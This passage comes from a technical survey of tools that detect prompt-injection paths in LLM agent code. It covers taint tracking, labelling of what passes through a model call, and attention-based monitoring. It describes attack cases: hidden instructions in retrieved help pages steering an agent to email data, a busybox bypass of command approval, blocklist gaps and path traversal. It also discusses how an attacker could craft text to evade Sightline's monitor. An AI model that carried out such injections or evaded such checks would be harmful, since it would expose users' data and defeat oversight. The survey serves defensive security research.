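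This approach requires manual work for every framework. Wang and colleagues modelled 143 constructs across five frameworks, from 15 in CrewAI to 48 in the OpenAI Agents SDK, and they have to update these models as the frameworks change.

A test compared AgentFlow with Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar, which mainly parse each program's syntax tree to recover agents and workflows. It used 60 projects, 20 from each of three frameworks that all the tools support.

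| Tool | Projects analysed | Agents | Capabilities | Control edges | Data edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Wiz | 60 | 284 | 35 | 185 | None |
| Agentic Radar | 31 | 149 | 54 | 352 | None |
| AgentFlow | 59 | 738 | 314 | 639 | 1,222 |

These are counts of what each tool reported, so they don't measure how much of it was correct. Agentic Radar's low totals are also partly due to the 29 projects on which it failed. It averaged about 11 control edges per project it analysed, the same as AgentFlow. A few projects must account for most of its edges, though, because the median project had only two edges of any kind. The clearer differences are in capabilities and data flow. Without data edges, a graph can show that the support agent may hand over to the mail agent, but not that text from the ticket goes with it.

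### Prompt-to-tool risks in 5,399 projects

To find risks, AgentFlow searches the graph for a prompt, an agent and a sensitive tool that meet three conditions. Data from the prompt must reach the agent, the agent must be able to reach the tool through control edges, and the agent's text must be able to enter the tool's arguments.

The analyst still has to inventory the untrusted inputs, because the conditions don't cover who can write the prompt. The analyst also has to check for approval steps and for tools that take no arguments. A tool behind an approval step still meets the conditions, because the control path runs through the policy node to the tool. A tool that cancels the current subscription may fail the third condition because it takes no arguments.

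Wang and colleagues ran the search on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub. It produced 4,357 findings in 238 projects, or 4.4% of the total. The paper's summary gives 238 as the number of risks, but it is the number of projects with at least one finding. In the largest group, 129 projects, the reachable tool sent something to the outside, which a list of interpreters alone would have missed. File access (74), SQL queries (42) and running commands or code (41) were less common.

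AgentFlow flagged 63 of 442 projects that use the OpenAI Agents SDK, but only 10 of 947 that use CrewAI. CrewAI projects may be safer, or AgentFlow may miss some of their tools because it models fewer constructs for CrewAI.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 reports by reading the source code, without running any attacks. They accepted 73. As with LLMSmith, the errors rarely came from the path itself. Of the 27 rejected reports, 25 contained a valid path from the prompt to the tool, but the tool was less dangerous than AgentFlow had assumed. Thirteen of these tools only read local files, seven ran read-only SQL, and five were restricted calculators.

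Some of those rejections depend on what the application protects. In the support assistant, a read-only version of `run_report` could still disclose other customers' orders, and `send_email` could pass them on. An analyst concerned with confidentiality would keep such a finding, which would raise the measured precision above 73%.

The researchers also examined 100 agents that had privileged tools but no report from AgentFlow, and found nine missed risks. The main causes were custom wrappers around commands or groups of tools, tools attached at run time, hand-written orchestration, and state and tool bindings specific to LangGraph, LangChain's library for agent workflows. Even at nine per 100, the missed risks could outnumber the detected ones if such unreported agents greatly outnumber the reported ones.

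### Calls that still escape

The support assistant in its original form is hard for AgentFlow to analyse because its loop and `TOOLS` dictionary are ordinary Python, with no framework construct to recognise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the tool is less effective on agents that developers structure in their own way, so the analyst may have to add the three edges by hand.

It gets harder if the shop moves the list of tools into a settings file:

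```python
for name in settings["tools"]:
    TOOLS[name] = getattr(shop_tools, name)
```

This is *dynamic registration*, because the dictionary is empty until the program runs. It also uses *reflection*, because `getattr` fetches a function by a name that the program computes. PyCG ignores the effects of `getattr`, so its graph doesn't connect the dictionary to anything. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, names the same two features as causes of incomplete evidence in a newer analyser, AgentSecGraph. A cautious analyst can treat every function in `shop_tools` as a tool, but this adds false paths to functions that aren't listed in the settings. Reading the settings file gives a better answer, as long as production uses that file.

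Tools on a remote MCP server run outside the application, so the analyst has no source code for them. AgentFlow can still record that an agent uses the server and whether calls to it need approval. Pysa's assumption for missing code, that taint going in also comes out, covers only the result returned to the application, not side effects such as sending an email or deleting a file. The analyst has to classify each remote tool from its description and documentation, but the server's operator can change what the tool does without any change to the application.

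Recorded runs can fill some of these gaps. The application sends its tool descriptions along with the prompt, so a log of these requests lists the tools available to the model in each call, however the program registered them. The analyst can then add the matching edges to the graph. The log covers only the configurations that ran, so if every recorded run handled a customer's ticket, the log won't list tools that the program offers only to staff.

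## Deciding what passes through the model call

With its new edges, the call graph of the support assistant connects `llm.choose_tool` to all three tools. The model's output can therefore trigger `send_email`, but the graph doesn't show whether a ticket or a help page can influence that output. To settle this, the analyst has to decide what passes through the model call, which has the form

```
o = M(T[p1, ..., pn])
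```

where `T` is the prompt template, `p1` to `pn` are the values in its placeholders, `M` is the model and `o` is the output. The assistant joins strings instead of filling a template, but the effect is the same. In the call that chooses a tool, `p1` is the ticket and `p2` is the text of the help pages. The results of earlier tool calls become further placeholders in later rounds. The analyst needs to know which of these values reach `o`.

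For an ordinary function, a dataflow summary describes what passes through, and an analyser can check a guessed summary against the function's code. In *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (2026), a language model proposes a summary, and an algorithm verifies that it covers every flow in the code for all inputs. This check can't be applied to a model call because there is no code to compare the summary with.

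What passes through the call also depends on the rest of the prompt. If the prompt is for a translation, most of a value's content reaches the output, but if it is a yes-or-no question, the output contains only a single decision. Both prompts may use the same library function, `llm.complete`, so one summary of that function can't describe every call to it.

### Nothing, everything or something in between

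The simplest assumption is that nothing passes through the model call, which means treating the model's output as new, clean data. An analyser that does this misses every injection path, because every such path runs through a model call.

The cautious approach is to assume that the output carries the taint of every input. Pysa does this by default for missing code, and the tool from He and colleagues comes close, since it clears only fixed prompts. This approach catches every path from a tainted placeholder, but also reports paths from values the model didn't use.

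Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, studied model calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories (a family is a repository with its forks). Between 12% and 14% of the placeholders did not reach the output, so the cautious assumption that every placeholder does is right about seven times in eight at a single call.

The errors build up when a program feeds one call's output into the next prompt. After a few calls, most of the data carries most of the marks, a problem known as *label creep*, and a reviewer has to read many findings whose supposed origin had no effect. A separate summary for each call site could reduce label creep by dropping unused values.

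### How PRISM labels a call

PRISM, a method from 2026, produces such summaries while treating the model as a black box. Its developers built 8,119 placeholder-output pairs from Python applications on GitHub. They used language models to reconstruct the calls, generate the outputs and label what happened to each placeholder's value. One value can receive several labels.

The 25 labels vary by how much of the value survives and by the form of the output. The first has five levels, from L4, where the output keeps the wording, down to L0, where nothing gets through. At L1, only a signal remains, such as a yes or no that depends on the value. The output may be ordinary language, structured data such as JSON, or something a machine can execute.

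| What happened to the value | Examples of labels | Does the value reach the output? |
|---|---|---|
| The output repeats or rewords it | Keyword Echo, Fragment Copy, Paraphrase Rewrite, Translation | Yes |
| The output condenses it | General Summarization | Yes |
| It determined a decision or a number | Binary Decision, Category Label, Computed Number, Ranking | Yes |
| The model created something new from it | Content Expansion, Code Snippet, CLI Commands | Yes |
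| It had no visible effect | Ignored | No |
| The model could not or would not use it | Missing Context, Missing Capabilities, Policy Refusal | No |

Only the four labels in the last two rows count as non-reachable. As a precaution, PRISM treats borderline cases as reachable, including Mostly Common Knowledge, the label for an output that relied on general knowledge and used little from the value.

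If `L(p)` is the set of labels for placeholder `p`, and `N` is the set of four non-reachable labels, the reachability predicate `R` and the taint rule are:

```
R(p) = 0      if every label in L(p) is in N
R(p) = 1      otherwise

taint(o) = 1  if some p has both taint(p) = 1 and R(p) = 1
taint(o) = 0  otherwise
```

A single label outside `N` lets taint through. The rule also applies to the output as a whole, so if the output is a tool call, the tool's name and all of its arguments become tainted together.

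### Both calls of the support assistant

Suppose a customer writes, "Where is order 1182? It should have come on Monday." The sorting call returns `delivery`. That word isn't in the ticket, so a search for copied text would find no flow, but the ticket did determine the category. Its label would be Category Label, and the rule marks `ticket.category` as tainted. `SORT_PROMPT` also influenced the answer, but the shop's developers wrote it, so it adds no taint.

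For the second prompt, the search retrieves a help page about delivery times. The model first asks for the order record. Once the record is in the prompt, the model writes an answer that also explains the usual delivery times. The labels might look like this:

| Call | Placeholder | Output | Likely label | `R` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | `ticket.text` | `delivery` | Category Label | 1 |
| Choosing a tool, round 1 | `ticket.text` | `lookup_order(1182)` | Fragment Copy | 1 |
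| Choosing a tool, round 1 | `pages` | `lookup_order(1182)` | Ignored | 0 |
| Choosing a tool, round 2 | `pages` | Answer to the customer | Paraphrase Rewrite | 1 |
| Choosing a tool, round 2 | Order record | Answer to the customer | Keyword Echo | 1 |

Both rounds run the same line of code, but `pages` gets a different result in each. An analyst who wants one summary for the call site should therefore count a placeholder as reachable if it reached the output in any recorded round.

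If the analyst had recorded only round 1, the rule would have removed every path that starts at a help page, including the one from a hidden instruction to `send_email`, the indirect injection that the shop most needs to find.

### The test on 353 pairs

PRISM tested whether the labels help find vulnerabilities. It drew 500 files at random from its collection and kept the 62 that contained a dangerous sink, such as `exec`, a SQL call or an outgoing web request. In 22 of these files, an attacker's content could reach the sink, and in the other 40, the model's output never reached it.

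The files gave 353 pairs of a placeholder and a sink. For each pair, three reviewers judged whether an attacker with full control of the placeholder's value could get content through the model's response to that sink. The majority vote was positive for 110 pairs.

The results use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Ranges cover the different models that the developers tried.

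| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Treat every placeholder as passing | 47.5% |
| Ask a language model directly | 50.0–62.8% |
| PRISM | 78.6–81.7% |

Treating every pair as passing finds all 110 positive pairs, but its precision is 31.2%, the share of positive pairs in the test. PRISM's gain over asking a model directly is large for every model family, including one that took no part in the labelling.

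However, the labels probably account for only a small part of this gain. PRISM's full procedure also has a language model read the code to check whether the output reaches the sink. In the first version of the study, which had 24 labels and reported the two steps separately, the labels alone removed 41 of the 353 pairs and raised precision from 31.2% to 34.6%. The code-reading step then cut the remaining false alarms from 204 to two. Most false alarms in this test come from code that never passes the output to the sink, which no label for the model call can detect.

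The first version reported an F1 of 92.3% for the full procedure, more than ten points above the best result in the revision.

The revision's error counts are also inconsistent. Its text gives 17 missed pairs and 17 false alarms for PRISM, which would make the F1 about 84.5%. Its results table implies about seven missed pairs and 39 false alarms for GPT-5.5, which matches the reported F1 of 81.7%. The difference matters to anyone choosing a tool, because the table implies fewer missed paths and more false alarms than the text does.

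The first version also reported how often pairs with each label reached a sink:

| Label | Positive pairs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code Snippet | 20 of 21 | 95.2% |
| Category Label | 11 of 21 | 52.4% |
| Content Expansion | 49 of 140 | 35.0% |
| Keyword Echo | 55 of 172 | 32.0% |
| Paraphrase Rewrite | 14 of 88 | 15.9% |
| Ignored | 7 of 49 | 14.3% |
| General Summarization | 1 of 43 | 2.3% |

Summarised values reached a sink less often than ignored ones, even though a summary depends on its input. This is probably because programs display summaries but execute code. The rates therefore describe what programs do with each kind of output. They are useful for deciding where to look first, but they don't give the probability that a value passes through the model.

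A second experiment, on *backward slices*, gives a better idea of how much code the labels can remove. A backward slice collects the lines that can affect a chosen point, in this case the arguments of a model call. PRISM's developers cut the lines that fed only non-reachable placeholders, which shrank the slices by an average of 1.1% over all 295 files. They also report an average of 23.1%, but this covers only the 14 files in which the labels removed anything. In 263 of the files, every placeholder counted as reachable, so the cautious assumption would have produced the same slices.

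### OpenClaw before and after repair

PRISM's developers also tried the method on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework written in TypeScript. They reviewed its closed prompt-injection issues and could still reproduce six on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They believe the other attacks failed because of the models' safety training. Each of the six issues produced two pairs, one from the code before the fix and one from the code after it.

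Before the repairs, all six attack texts were labeled Content Expansion because the model used them to generate actions. After the repairs, five were labeled Ignored and one Policy Refusal. PRISM therefore flagged every vulnerable version and none of the repaired ones, for an F1 of 100%. In the first version of the study, a language model that judged the code directly found four of the six vulnerabilities and wrongly flagged one repair.

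The perfect score doesn't show whether labels from ordinary values would have predicted the vulnerabilities, because the values in this test were attacks. Each label records whether the model acted on the text or instead ignored or refused it. An attack works only if the model acts on the text, so the labels mostly restate whether the attack succeeded.

One of the repairs also does not fit PRISM's account well. OpenClaw can ask the user to approve a command and, if the user chooses "allow always", store a rule that permits it in future. NVD's *CVE-2026-22175 Detail* describes a way to bypass this check with `busybox`, a single program that contains many commands, including a shell. According to OpenClaw's advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-gwqp-86q6-w47g* (2026) reproduces, the stored rule named `busybox` itself instead of the command inside it. After one such approval, an attacker could run anything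 through `busybox`.

The fix makes each approval apply to the inner command and refuses the command when OpenClaw can't identify it safely. This check runs after the model produces its tool call. But PRISM's developers report that the patch made the model refuse, so they changed the label from Content Expansion to Policy Refusal.

The advisory describes no change that would make a model refuse, so the model may have refused for some other reason, such as ordinary variation between runs. The repaired program should be safe even when the model produces the hostile command, because the new check sits between the model's output and the shell. A label for the model call can't confirm this kind of repair, so the analyst has to examine the check itself.

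### Content and influence

A value can affect an output without appearing in it. With the subscription tool, for example, a customer writes "please stop charging me", and the model returns `cancel_subscription()`. The tool call contains no text from the ticket, but the ticket determined which action the model took.

Ordinary programs have the same kind of flow:

```python
if "stop charging me" in ticket.text:
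    cancel_subscription()
```

The ticket controls whether the program calls the function, even though no data from the ticket enters it. This is an *implicit flow*, and an analyser that follows only assignments and arguments will miss it. PRISM's decision labels cover the corresponding case in a model call. Xu and colleagues likewise count a value as reaching the output if it determines a decision, a selection or even the output's format.

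This works when the influence shows in the recorded run. If the ticket had said something else, the program above would have skipped the cancellation, but an analyst could still read the condition in the code. A model call has no condition to read, so the recorded output is the only evidence that PRISM has. Its labels therefore answer a narrower question than the one an injection path raises:

```
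Observed use:          does M(T[..., v, ...]) reflect the recorded value v?
Attacker's influence:  is there any value w for which M(T[..., w, ...])
                       leads to a harmful action?
```

The ordinary delivery page from the example had no visible effect in round 1, so the label Ignored is correct for it. But a page in the same position with instructions to email the order record to an outside address might well have a visible effect, and the label doesn't rule that out.

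The taint rule makes this gap more serious. `R` changes the result only when a placeholder is tainted, since a trusted placeholder has no taint to pass on. Every path the rule removes therefore starts from a value that an attacker may control, and ordinary values are the least reliable guide in that case.

Each of the four non-reachable labels can become wrong for a different reason. An attacker can replace text that the model ignored with text that is harder to ignore. If the model lacked context, the attacker may be able to supply it in the same placeholder. A developer may add a tool that gives the model a capability it lacked. A refusal can disappear when the attacker rephrases the request or the shop switches to another model.

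The 353 pairs contain some evidence of this, because the labels came from ordinary runs, while the reviewers considered an attacker who controls the value. In the revised study, four of the 30 pairs labelled Ignored propagated to the sink. PRISM would not necessarily drop all four paths, since a second label can keep a placeholder reachable. In the first version, seven pairs labelled Ignored propagated, but the rule removed only two of them. In one case that the labels missed, a system prompt subtly shaped the style of generated code.

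Two wrong removals out of 41 is a low rate, but that rate depends on the reviewers' judgement of what an attacker could achieve, which they based on the code, the prompt and the recorded output. Someone who tried many hostile values might find more paths, or might find that some of the supposed paths don't work.

For a security review, it is safer to treat every untrusted placeholder as reachable, whatever its label. The exception is a value that ordinary code has restricted so tightly that it can't carry instructions, such as an integer. The value may still influence which tool the model chooses, but a number is much easier to reason about than free text.

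Reviewers can still use the labels to decide which placeholders to examine first. A placeholder that shaped generated code deserves attention before one the model seemed to ignore. In the support assistant, both `ticket.text` and `pages` stay reachable, and the taint from each continues to the tool's name and every argument.

### What "sound relative to its labelling" promises

An analysis is *sound* if it misses no flow of the kind it claims to cover. PRISM's developers claim that their model is sound with respect to its labelling, meaning that the rule never drops a real flow if every placeholder that reaches the output gets at least one label outside `N`. This follows from the definition of `R`. They do not claim that the labels are correct, and they acknowledge that the rule fails if a reachable placeholder gets only non-reachable labels.

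Labelling models from different families agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.77, and humans agreed with models at 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These scores make careless labelling unlikely. But all the labellers saw the same output, produced from the same ordinary value, so they could agree completely and still miss what a hostile value would do.

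The developers also estimate a 0.09% chance of meeting a behaviour that their labels don't cover. They use the Good–Turing method, which estimates the chance of seeing something new from the number of kinds seen only once so far. A low figure means that the list of labels is nearly complete. It doesn't measure how often a labeller picks the wrong label, and a real flow mislabelled as Ignored would not count as a new behaviour.

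The verified summaries in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* give a much stronger guarantee, because the check covers all possible inputs to a method. PRISM's developers say a comparable proof would need a formal description of the model's behaviour, which they can't obtain from outside. Their summary is also tied to the model that produced the outputs, so a team that changes models would need to relabel the calls.

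### Reading the model's attention

Labelling is slow as well as uncertain. Xu and colleagues, who used PRISM's labelling procedure to get their reference answers, report that it takes 12.9 seconds and costs about four US cents per pair for each labelling model. Their tool, Sightline, replaces the labelling models with evidence from inside a model and takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds for a whole call.

The evidence is *attention*, the set of weights that determines how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions. A model computes these weights in many separate units called heads. Sightline works in four steps:

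1. Run an open model once over the recorded prompt and output.
2. Record how much attention each head pays to each placeholder while predicting the output.
3. Combine these values into a score with a classifier trained on labelled calls.
4. Count the placeholder as reachable if its score is above a threshold.

If the application uses a closed model, an open model can read the recorded text instead. In tests on four models, this was about as accurate as using the original model to read its own calls.

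Xu and colleagues proved that a small change in a placeholder can affect the output of a standard transformer only through a path of attention. In practice every placeholder receives at least a little attention, so this result alone doesn't rule out any placeholder. A model may also attend strongly to a delimiter that has no effect on its answer.

Weak attention doesn't prove safety either. The researchers constructed a case in which an attention head gives a placeholder a weight of about two billionths, yet putting a different value in that placeholder changes the output. This corresponds to a branch that a program didn't take. None of the real flows in their data received so little attention, but the values in those flows weren't attacks.

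Since attention can't determine what passes through the model call, Sightline limits its errors statistically. It takes one known flow from each of many repository families and ranks these flows by score. With 999 families and a target error rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A flow from a new family has at most a 1% chance of scoring below the threshold if that family resembles the others.

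At this setting, Sightline removed 43.9–65.6% of the placeholders that did not reach the output, depending on the model. Those placeholders are a small minority, so this was roughly 5–9% of all placeholders. The best competing method on each model removed less than two-thirds as many.

The 1% limit is an average over calls like those used to set the threshold. An attacker has no reason to produce such calls, so the limit doesn't apply to text written to defeat the analysis. Sightline also shares PRISM's difficulty with ordinary values when an analyst uses it on old recordings.

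It works better when a program computes the summary during the run, because the summary then concerns the value the attacker actually sent. Xu and colleagues tried this on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, with a looser target of 5%. Sightline removed half of the unnecessary taint marks, and a policy that blocked any action that had side effects and carried an untrusted mark still stopped all 34 attack calls.

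Thirty-four calls are too few to rule out a miss rate of several per cent. The attacks also came from the benchmark and were not designed to evade Sightline. An attacker who knew about the tool could look for wording that changes the model's choice of action while keeping the score below the threshold.

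## Following the model's output to a privileged action

Once the model's output carries taint, the rest of the path runs through ordinary code that an analyser can read. The analyser still has to recognise the model call, which developers often put inside a class of their own. It also has to keep track of the output while the program parses it and passes it between functions. TaintP2X, the extension of Pysa from He and colleagues, does this in five steps:

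1. Mark the outputs of known model libraries as taint sources.
2. Find the application's own wrappers around those libraries and mark their outputs too.
3. Follow taint forwards from the sources, and search backwards from the sinks.
4. Keep the functions that both searches reach, and check that data flows through them from source to sink.
5. Use a language model to discard findings that have a fixed prompt or an effective sanitizer.

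### Recognising the model call

Two of the researchers separately searched papers, documentation and open-source projects for functions that return a model's output, then merged their lists into one of 97 predefined sources. Of these, 49 are interfaces from model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and 48 are methods in third-party libraries that pass requests on to a provider. The researchers acknowledge that the list can't be complete because these libraries change quickly.

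The support assistant would defeat a search for calls to these functions alone if the shop rewrote it like this:

```python
class ShopModel:
    def ask(self, prompt):
        reply = litellm.completion(model=MODEL, messages=as_chat(prompt))
        return reply.choices[0].message.content

def parse_call(text):
    data = json.loads(text)
    return data["name"], data["arguments"]

def handle_ticket(ticket):
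    pages = search_help_pages(ticket.text)
    text = shop_model.ask(SUPPORT_PROMPT + ticket.text + pages)
    name, arguments = parse_call(text)
    if name == "run_report":
        return run_report(arguments["query"])
    ...

def run_report(query):
    return cursor.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The prompt now specifies a JSON reply, and the code has a separate branch for each tool, so the call graph needs no added edges. But `handle_ticket` calls `ask` rather than a model library, and `ask` isn't on any list of known model calls.

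TaintP2X parses the code and finds `litellm.completion`, a predefined source, inside `ask`. It extracts the method and the parts of the class it depends on, then asks a language model whether the method acts as a taint source. The reply is a short JSON record with the method's name, a verdict and an explanation. If the verdict is yes, TaintP2X writes a declaration that makes Pysa treat the return value of `ShopModel.ask` as tainted.

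Pysa could probably infer this without the extra step, since `ask` directly returns the library's reply. The step helps when an analyser loses track of the reply inside the wrapper, for example because one method stores it in a nested object and another returns it. This seems to be common. When He and colleagues scanned 4,772 repositories, wrapper discovery raised the number of true findings from 79 to 95.

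### Searching from both ends

The forward search starts at `ShopModel.ask`. Its return value is tainted, so `text` is tainted too. `parse_call` then passes taint from its argument to its results. `json.loads` turns a string into a dictionary but leaves the SQL inside it unchanged, so it is not a sanitizer for the database. An analyser that treated the dictionary as new data would lose the path here. The taint continues to `arguments["query"]` and into `run_report`.

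The backward search starts at the sinks. TaintP2X has 236, most of which run code or commands, access files, query databases or send network requests. In this program, the sink `cursor.execute` receives `query`, a parameter of `run_report`. Any value a caller passes as `query` reaches the database, so the search marks the parameter and moves on to the callers.

If `S_f` is the set of functions that the forward search reaches and `S_b` is the set that the backward search reaches, the candidates are their intersection:

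```
I = S_f ∩ S_b
```

Suppose that the program also contains `sort_ticket`, which stores a category chosen by the model, and `nightly_sales`, which calls `run_report` with a fixed query.

| Function | In `S_f` | In `S_b` |
|---|---|---|
| `ShopModel.ask` | Yes | No |
| `sort_ticket` | Yes | No |
| `nightly_sales` | No | Yes |
| `handle_ticket` | Yes | Yes |
| `run_report` | Yes | Yes |

The intersection removes the sorting step and the nightly job. It doesn't prove that a flow exists, though. If `handle_ticket` only displayed the model's text and separately ran a fixed query, it would still be in both sets. TaintP2X therefore checks for an unbroken flow of data through each candidate, which in this case is:

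```
litellm.completion -> ShopModel.ask -> text -> parse_call
    -> arguments["query"] -> run_report -> cursor.execute
```

In the last step, TaintP2X reviews this finding. It first collects the variables and settings that make up the prompt. It keeps the finding if any of them comes from user input, a function parameter or other changing data, as `ticket.text` does.

TaintP2X then has a language model read the functions along the path and judge whether any of them makes the data safe. The shop might add a function called `validate_sql_query`, an example also used by He and colleagues, that rejects any query containing `UNION` or `OR 1=1`. The name suggests a sanitizer, but the function would allow `SELECT * FROM customers`, which contains neither phrase, so TaintP2X should keep the finding.

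The same search would probably miss `send_email` unless the analyst adds it to the sinks. The only email sink in the flows that He and colleagues report is a Python function that attaches content to a message.

### Two paths with weak guards

He and colleagues describe two real paths in which a guard failed. AnyNode, a component of the visual workflow tool ComfyUI, has a model write Python code from the user's description, checks the code for forbidden names such as `eval`, `os` and `subprocess`, and then runs it with `exec`. The list of forbidden names omitted `io.FileIO`, which can write files. The researchers' prompt led the model to write code that used file functions missing from the list and created a file on the host.

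In gpt-engineer, which edits a codebase to meet a goal stated in plain language, one model call chooses the files and a second writes the changes. Both outputs reach the same file operation, the first as the path and the second as the content. The program requires every path to begin with `/tmp/repo/`, but it checks this before resolving the path. As a result, `/tmp/repo/../../root/hacked.txt` passes the check, and the operating system resolves it to `/root/hacked.txt`.

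A tool that only looked for a check would have dismissed both findings. To confirm them, someone has to compare the check with everything the sink accepts.

### The test on 35 known vulnerabilities

TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities, or 77.1%. LLMSmith, the backward search for code execution, found 17. AgentFuzz, which attacks a running application with generated prompts, found 7. But the two older tools could not analyse most of the cases they missed (13 of 18 for LLMSmith and 23 of 28 for AgentFuzz).

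The table counts results by type of vulnerability. For the older tools, it shows how many vulnerabilities they found among those they could analyse. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means making the application's server send a request the attacker chooses.

| Type | Cases | TaintP2X | LLMSmith | AgentFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 22 | 18 | 17 of 22 | 3 of 4 |
| SQL injection | 7 | 4 | None analysed | 3 of 3 |
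| File access | 4 | 4 | None analysed | 0 of 4 |
| SSRF | 2 | 1 | None analysed | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 35 | 27 | 17 of 22 | 7 of 12 |

TaintP2X was ahead of LLMSmith by one case on code injection, the only type that LLMSmith covers. Its larger overall lead comes from covering more kinds of sink. It also did better than AgentFuzz on their shared cases, finding 10 of the 12, but each of the older tools found two vulnerabilities that TaintP2X missed. A team that can run the application therefore has a reason to use both static and dynamic tools.

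The test set is also narrow. LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vanna.AI account for 24 of the 35 cases, so results on those three libraries strongly affect the score. Because all 35 cases are real vulnerabilities, the test measures recall but not false alarms.

### The scan of 4,772 repositories

For a larger test, He and colleagues collected 41,266 GitHub repositories that create a model client and contain a sensitive sink, then kept the 4,772 with at least 50 stars. TaintP2X reported 101 paths in 75 (1.6%) of these projects.

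| Where the path ends | Paths |
|---|---|
| Code or command execution | 74 |
| File access | 15 |
| Network requests | 9 |
| Email content | 2 |
| SQL queries | 1 |

The single SQL path probably has more to do with the tool's list of sinks than with the safety of database code, since AgentFlow flagged 42 projects for SQL queries in a collection of similar size.

The researchers submitted 40 issues to the projects' developers, who confirmed seven and had fixed five by the time of publication. They did not submit other findings, mainly because an advisory or the documentation already covered them, the impact was low, or the code was a test or demonstration. Only a small part of the 101 paths therefore has independent confirmation. Seven confirmations out of 40 should not be read as a precision of 17.5%, because some maintainers may not have answered.

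### What each stage contributes

He and colleagues repeated the scan with some stages switched off. In the table, "validation" is the step in which a language model judges each path and its sanitizers, and "prompt check" is the test for a fixed prompt.

| Stages in use | Flagged | True | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taint tracking | 218 | 79 | 139 | 36.2% |
| Taint tracking, wrapper discovery | 263 | 95 | 168 | 36.1% |
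| Taint tracking, validation | 111 | 69 | 42 | 62.2% |
| Taint tracking, wrapper discovery, validation | 132 | 85 | 47 | 64.4% |
| All stages, including the prompt check | 114 | 78 | 36 | 68.4% |

Wrapper discovery works best with validation, which reduces the number of false findings it adds from 29 to five. It adds 16 true findings either way.

Validation is worth using in most reviews because it removes 121 false alarms and loses 10 true findings. The prompt check is harder to justify because it removes 11 false alarms and loses 7 true findings. In principle it should lose none, since a model call with a fixed prompt has no injection path, but the language model may have misjudged some prompts as fixed when part of the text came from elsewhere. A security team could use the prompt check to rank findings and still review the ones it rejects.

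The remaining 36 false alarms had three main causes. Some functions resembled a model interface but weren't one. TaintP2X also overestimated the danger of some sinks, such as `subprocess.Popen` with `shell=False`, which starts a program without passing the text to a shell. This setting doesn't help if the model can choose the program, so an analyst should still check the arguments. The third cause was guards that work only at run time, such as lists of permitted values.

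He and colleagues do not reconcile the 78 true findings in the ablation with the 101 paths in 75 projects. The unit of the ablation's counts is also unclear. In the first two rows, the flagged and unflagged items add up to 4,772, so the unit appears to be the repository, but the text calls the flagged items call chains. Neither reading produces the reported totals.

The reported number of missed findings is also too low. With wrapper discovery and validation, the researchers report no false negatives, although the true findings fall from 95 to 85. With all stages, they report four, although 17 true findings are lost. The complete tool therefore keeps 78 of the 95 true findings, or 82%, whereas the reported counts imply 95%. Even the 82% doesn't account for any paths in the repositories that taint tracking never flagged.

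He and colleagues also had three experts audit 100 paths that the model-assisted stages had identified or removed. The experts and the language model agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.85. But the ablation implies a kappa of only about 0.57 for validation, which matched the final verdict on 206 of 263 candidates. Results changed little when the researchers substituted other models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the judgements are stable, though they could still be wrong.

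### The same sink in three programs

Taint tracking takes effort to set up, and many teams use lighter scanners that look for dangerous calls or suspicious patterns. The weakness of searching for a sink alone is easy to see in three versions of `run_report`:

```python
def run_report_a(query):
    return cursor.execute(query).fetchall()

def run_report_b(query):
    query = DAILY_TOTALS
    return cursor.execute(query).fetchall()

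def run_report_c(query):
    if query not in APPROVED_QUERIES:
        raise ValueError("query not allowed")
    return cursor.execute(query).fetchall()
```

All three versions contain the same call, but the model's control over the SQL differs. The model controls the SQL in the first and has no influence over it in the second. In the third, it can choose only from queries the shop has approved. Cui makes this point with three tools that run shell commands, and built AgentSecGraph to record each sink along with its source and any visible guard.

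AgentSecGraph found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 agent repositories and connected 41% of them to a recognised source within the local code. The rest include both operations that no outside value reaches and operations whose source the tool failed to trace. Cui reproduced a separate set of 22 behaviours. In 20 of them, guards or limits on use ruled out a vulnerability under the tested conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, and another was awaiting disclosure. A list of dangerous calls is therefore a reasonable place to start a review, but its length is a poor estimate of how many vulnerabilities a program has.

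### Agent Audit

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for Python that includes taint tracking within one function at a time. It treats function parameters, web requests and the results of LangChain's `chain.invoke()` as sources. If a function has a decorator such as `@tool`, the scanner gives its findings a higher confidence score because a model will probably supply the arguments.

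This shortcut works well for simple tools. If the shop adds `@tool` to `run_report`, Agent Audit can follow `query` to `cursor.execute` without finding the model call, the wrapper or the JSON parser. But it loses the path if `run_report` passes the query to a helper function that calls the database. It can also report that user text enters a system prompt, but it doesn't connect that finding to the SQL.

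The confidence scores can hide a real flaw. A finding in a tool function starts at 0.90, and a call that looks like a sanitizer multiplies this by 0.20. Agent Audit suppresses findings below 0.30, so it would suppress the resulting score of 0.18. It counts `isinstance`, which checks a value's type, as a sanitizer. If the shop added a check that `query` is a string, the scanner would probably drop the finding, although a harmful query is a string too.

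On a benchmark of 22 samples with 42 vulnerabilities, Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms. Semgrep, a general pattern-matching scanner, found 10, and Bandit, a scanner for Python, found 11. Fewer than half of the vulnerabilities concern injection:

| Group | Vulnerabilities | Agent Audit | Semgrep | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection and code execution | 19 | 19 | 9 | 11 |
| MCP and components | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
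| Data and authentication | 14 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that their tool has four times the recall of Semgrep, but for injection and code execution it has about twice the recall. Much of the remaining advantage comes from finding leaked credentials and unsafe MCP settings, which are worth finding but don't involve following a model's output.

### ClawAudit's rules for agent runtimes

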